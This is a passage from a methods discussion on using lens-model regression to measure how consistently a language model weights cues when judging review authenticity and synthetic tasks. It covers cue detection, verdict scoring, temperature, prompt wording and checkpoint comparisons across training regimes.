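The researcher knows every cue in the synthetic task, but the list of 15 cues for the reviews is certainly incomplete, because classifiers that count words separate real from fake reviews far better than those cues do.

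One way to look for missing cues is to add candidates to the regressions and see which ones lower $C$. In two experiments, *You don't know what this means to me* made some items personally significant to people or asked how significant they were. People expected to remember the significant items better, and they did. Adding significance to the regressions lowered $C$, while adding familiarity from an earlier encounter did not. A researcher could test candidate cues for a language model in the same way. If the judge uses a missing cue that is unrelated to the truth, that cue won't affect $C$, and the only sign of it would be a rise in the averaged $R_s$ when the researcher adds it.

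A regression can also miss a cue that the judge did use, making it look as if the judge ignored it. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* (Beckstead, 2007) gives a way to calculate how likely this is. With 50 cases and four cues, a regression would detect a cue weight of .20 nearly nine times in ten for a judge with an $R_s$ of .90, but only about a third of the time for a judge with an $R_s$ of .50. Counting the significant cues would therefore suggest that the less consistent judge used fewer, even if both gave the cue the same weight.

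Correlated cues make individual weights uncertain, because the regression can't reliably separate their effects on the judgment. $G$ is less affected, but it can fail to show that the model relies on the wrong cue in a correlated pair. The synthetic test cases therefore keep the cues independent. With the reviews, the researcher could rewrite some texts to change only one cue, as *What Counts as Evidence?* did with its scenarios.

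The judge may also combine cues in some way other than a weighted sum. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* contrasts the regression version of the lens model with a "fast-and-frugal" one. A fast-and-frugal judge might check the cues in order of importance and stop at the first that favours one answer. To look for such rules, the researcher can add squares and products of the cues to the regression (21 extra terms for six cues), or fit a more flexible statistical model to the averaged judgments. If the new model predicts those judgments much better than the weighted sum does, the judge was following a rule other than a weighted sum.

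In the synthetic task, any repeatable variation in the judgments that is still unexplained must come from details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the measurements or the case's phrasing. To confirm this, the researcher would describe each test case a second way and run it another 20 times. If the averaged judgments agree within each description but differ between the two, the judge is repeatable but uneven.

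### Verdicts, temperature and wording

Yes-or-no verdicts are a poor basis for $R_s$ because they can make pure level bias look like a loss of control. A judge might follow a weighted sum exactly but report only whether the total is above a cutoff. If the totals follow a bell curve and half the verdicts are "high", its $R_s$ is about .80. If the cutoff drifts until 90% are "high", $R_s$ falls to about .58, although the judge still applies its weights perfectly.

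A graded score avoids most of this. Asking the model for a number from 0 to 100 may not work, because outcome-only reward tends to push stated confidence to the extremes. The difference in log-probability between "high" and "low" is better, since it still ranks the cases when every verdict is the same. In the version with reasoning, the researcher would have the model write its reasoning 20 times and read this score at the end of each run. In the verdict-only version, the score is essentially the same on every run, so only the randomly drawn verdict varies, and the researcher can calculate that variation from the probabilities.

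All the copies should use the same temperature, preferably the one used in training. At temperature zero, the researcher would miss most of the variation in question. For a single verdict, a model whose log-odds have all doubled behaves exactly like the original at half the temperature. The researcher could therefore lower the starting model's temperature until its reruns agree as often as the trained model's do. Simple sharpening would not fully explain any remaining difference in $G$ or $R_s$.

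Results from one wording of the question may not generalise. In *Represented but misread*, putting the question before the text changed the measured effect of post-training on a given model and set of texts by an average of .30 on the paper's sensitivity scale. The typical effect was .43. Only 8 of 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three wordings. Researchers should use several wordings but analyse the reruns of each separately, so that the effects of wording aren't mistaken for random variation.

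### Comparing judges with different accuracy

The four kinds of training will almost certainly produce judges of different accuracy. If the outcome-trained copies learn faster than the supervised ones, they might have a higher $R_s$ after the same number of cases only because they are further along. The amount of training can also differ for the same number of cases, because in reinforcement learning the model generates several answers to each case.

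Comparing checkpoints with equal achievement introduces its own distortion. In the synthetic task, achievement is close to $G R_e R_s$, so at equal achievement and predictability, a judge with lower $R_s$ must have higher $G$. The comparison can show whether a judge's errors come more from poor control or poor knowledge, but not whether the reward damaged either.

It would be better to plot $G$ against $R_s$ for every checkpoint, from the starting model to the end of training. If outcome-only reward damages control, $R_s$ should fall during outcome-only training while $G$ holds steady, and this should not happen during supervised training. If outcome-only reward teaches the wrong cues, $G$ should fall on the test cases. Both measures could also improve at first, and then one could decline once the model has seen the same cases too often. A comparison of only the first and last checkpoints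 would miss this change.
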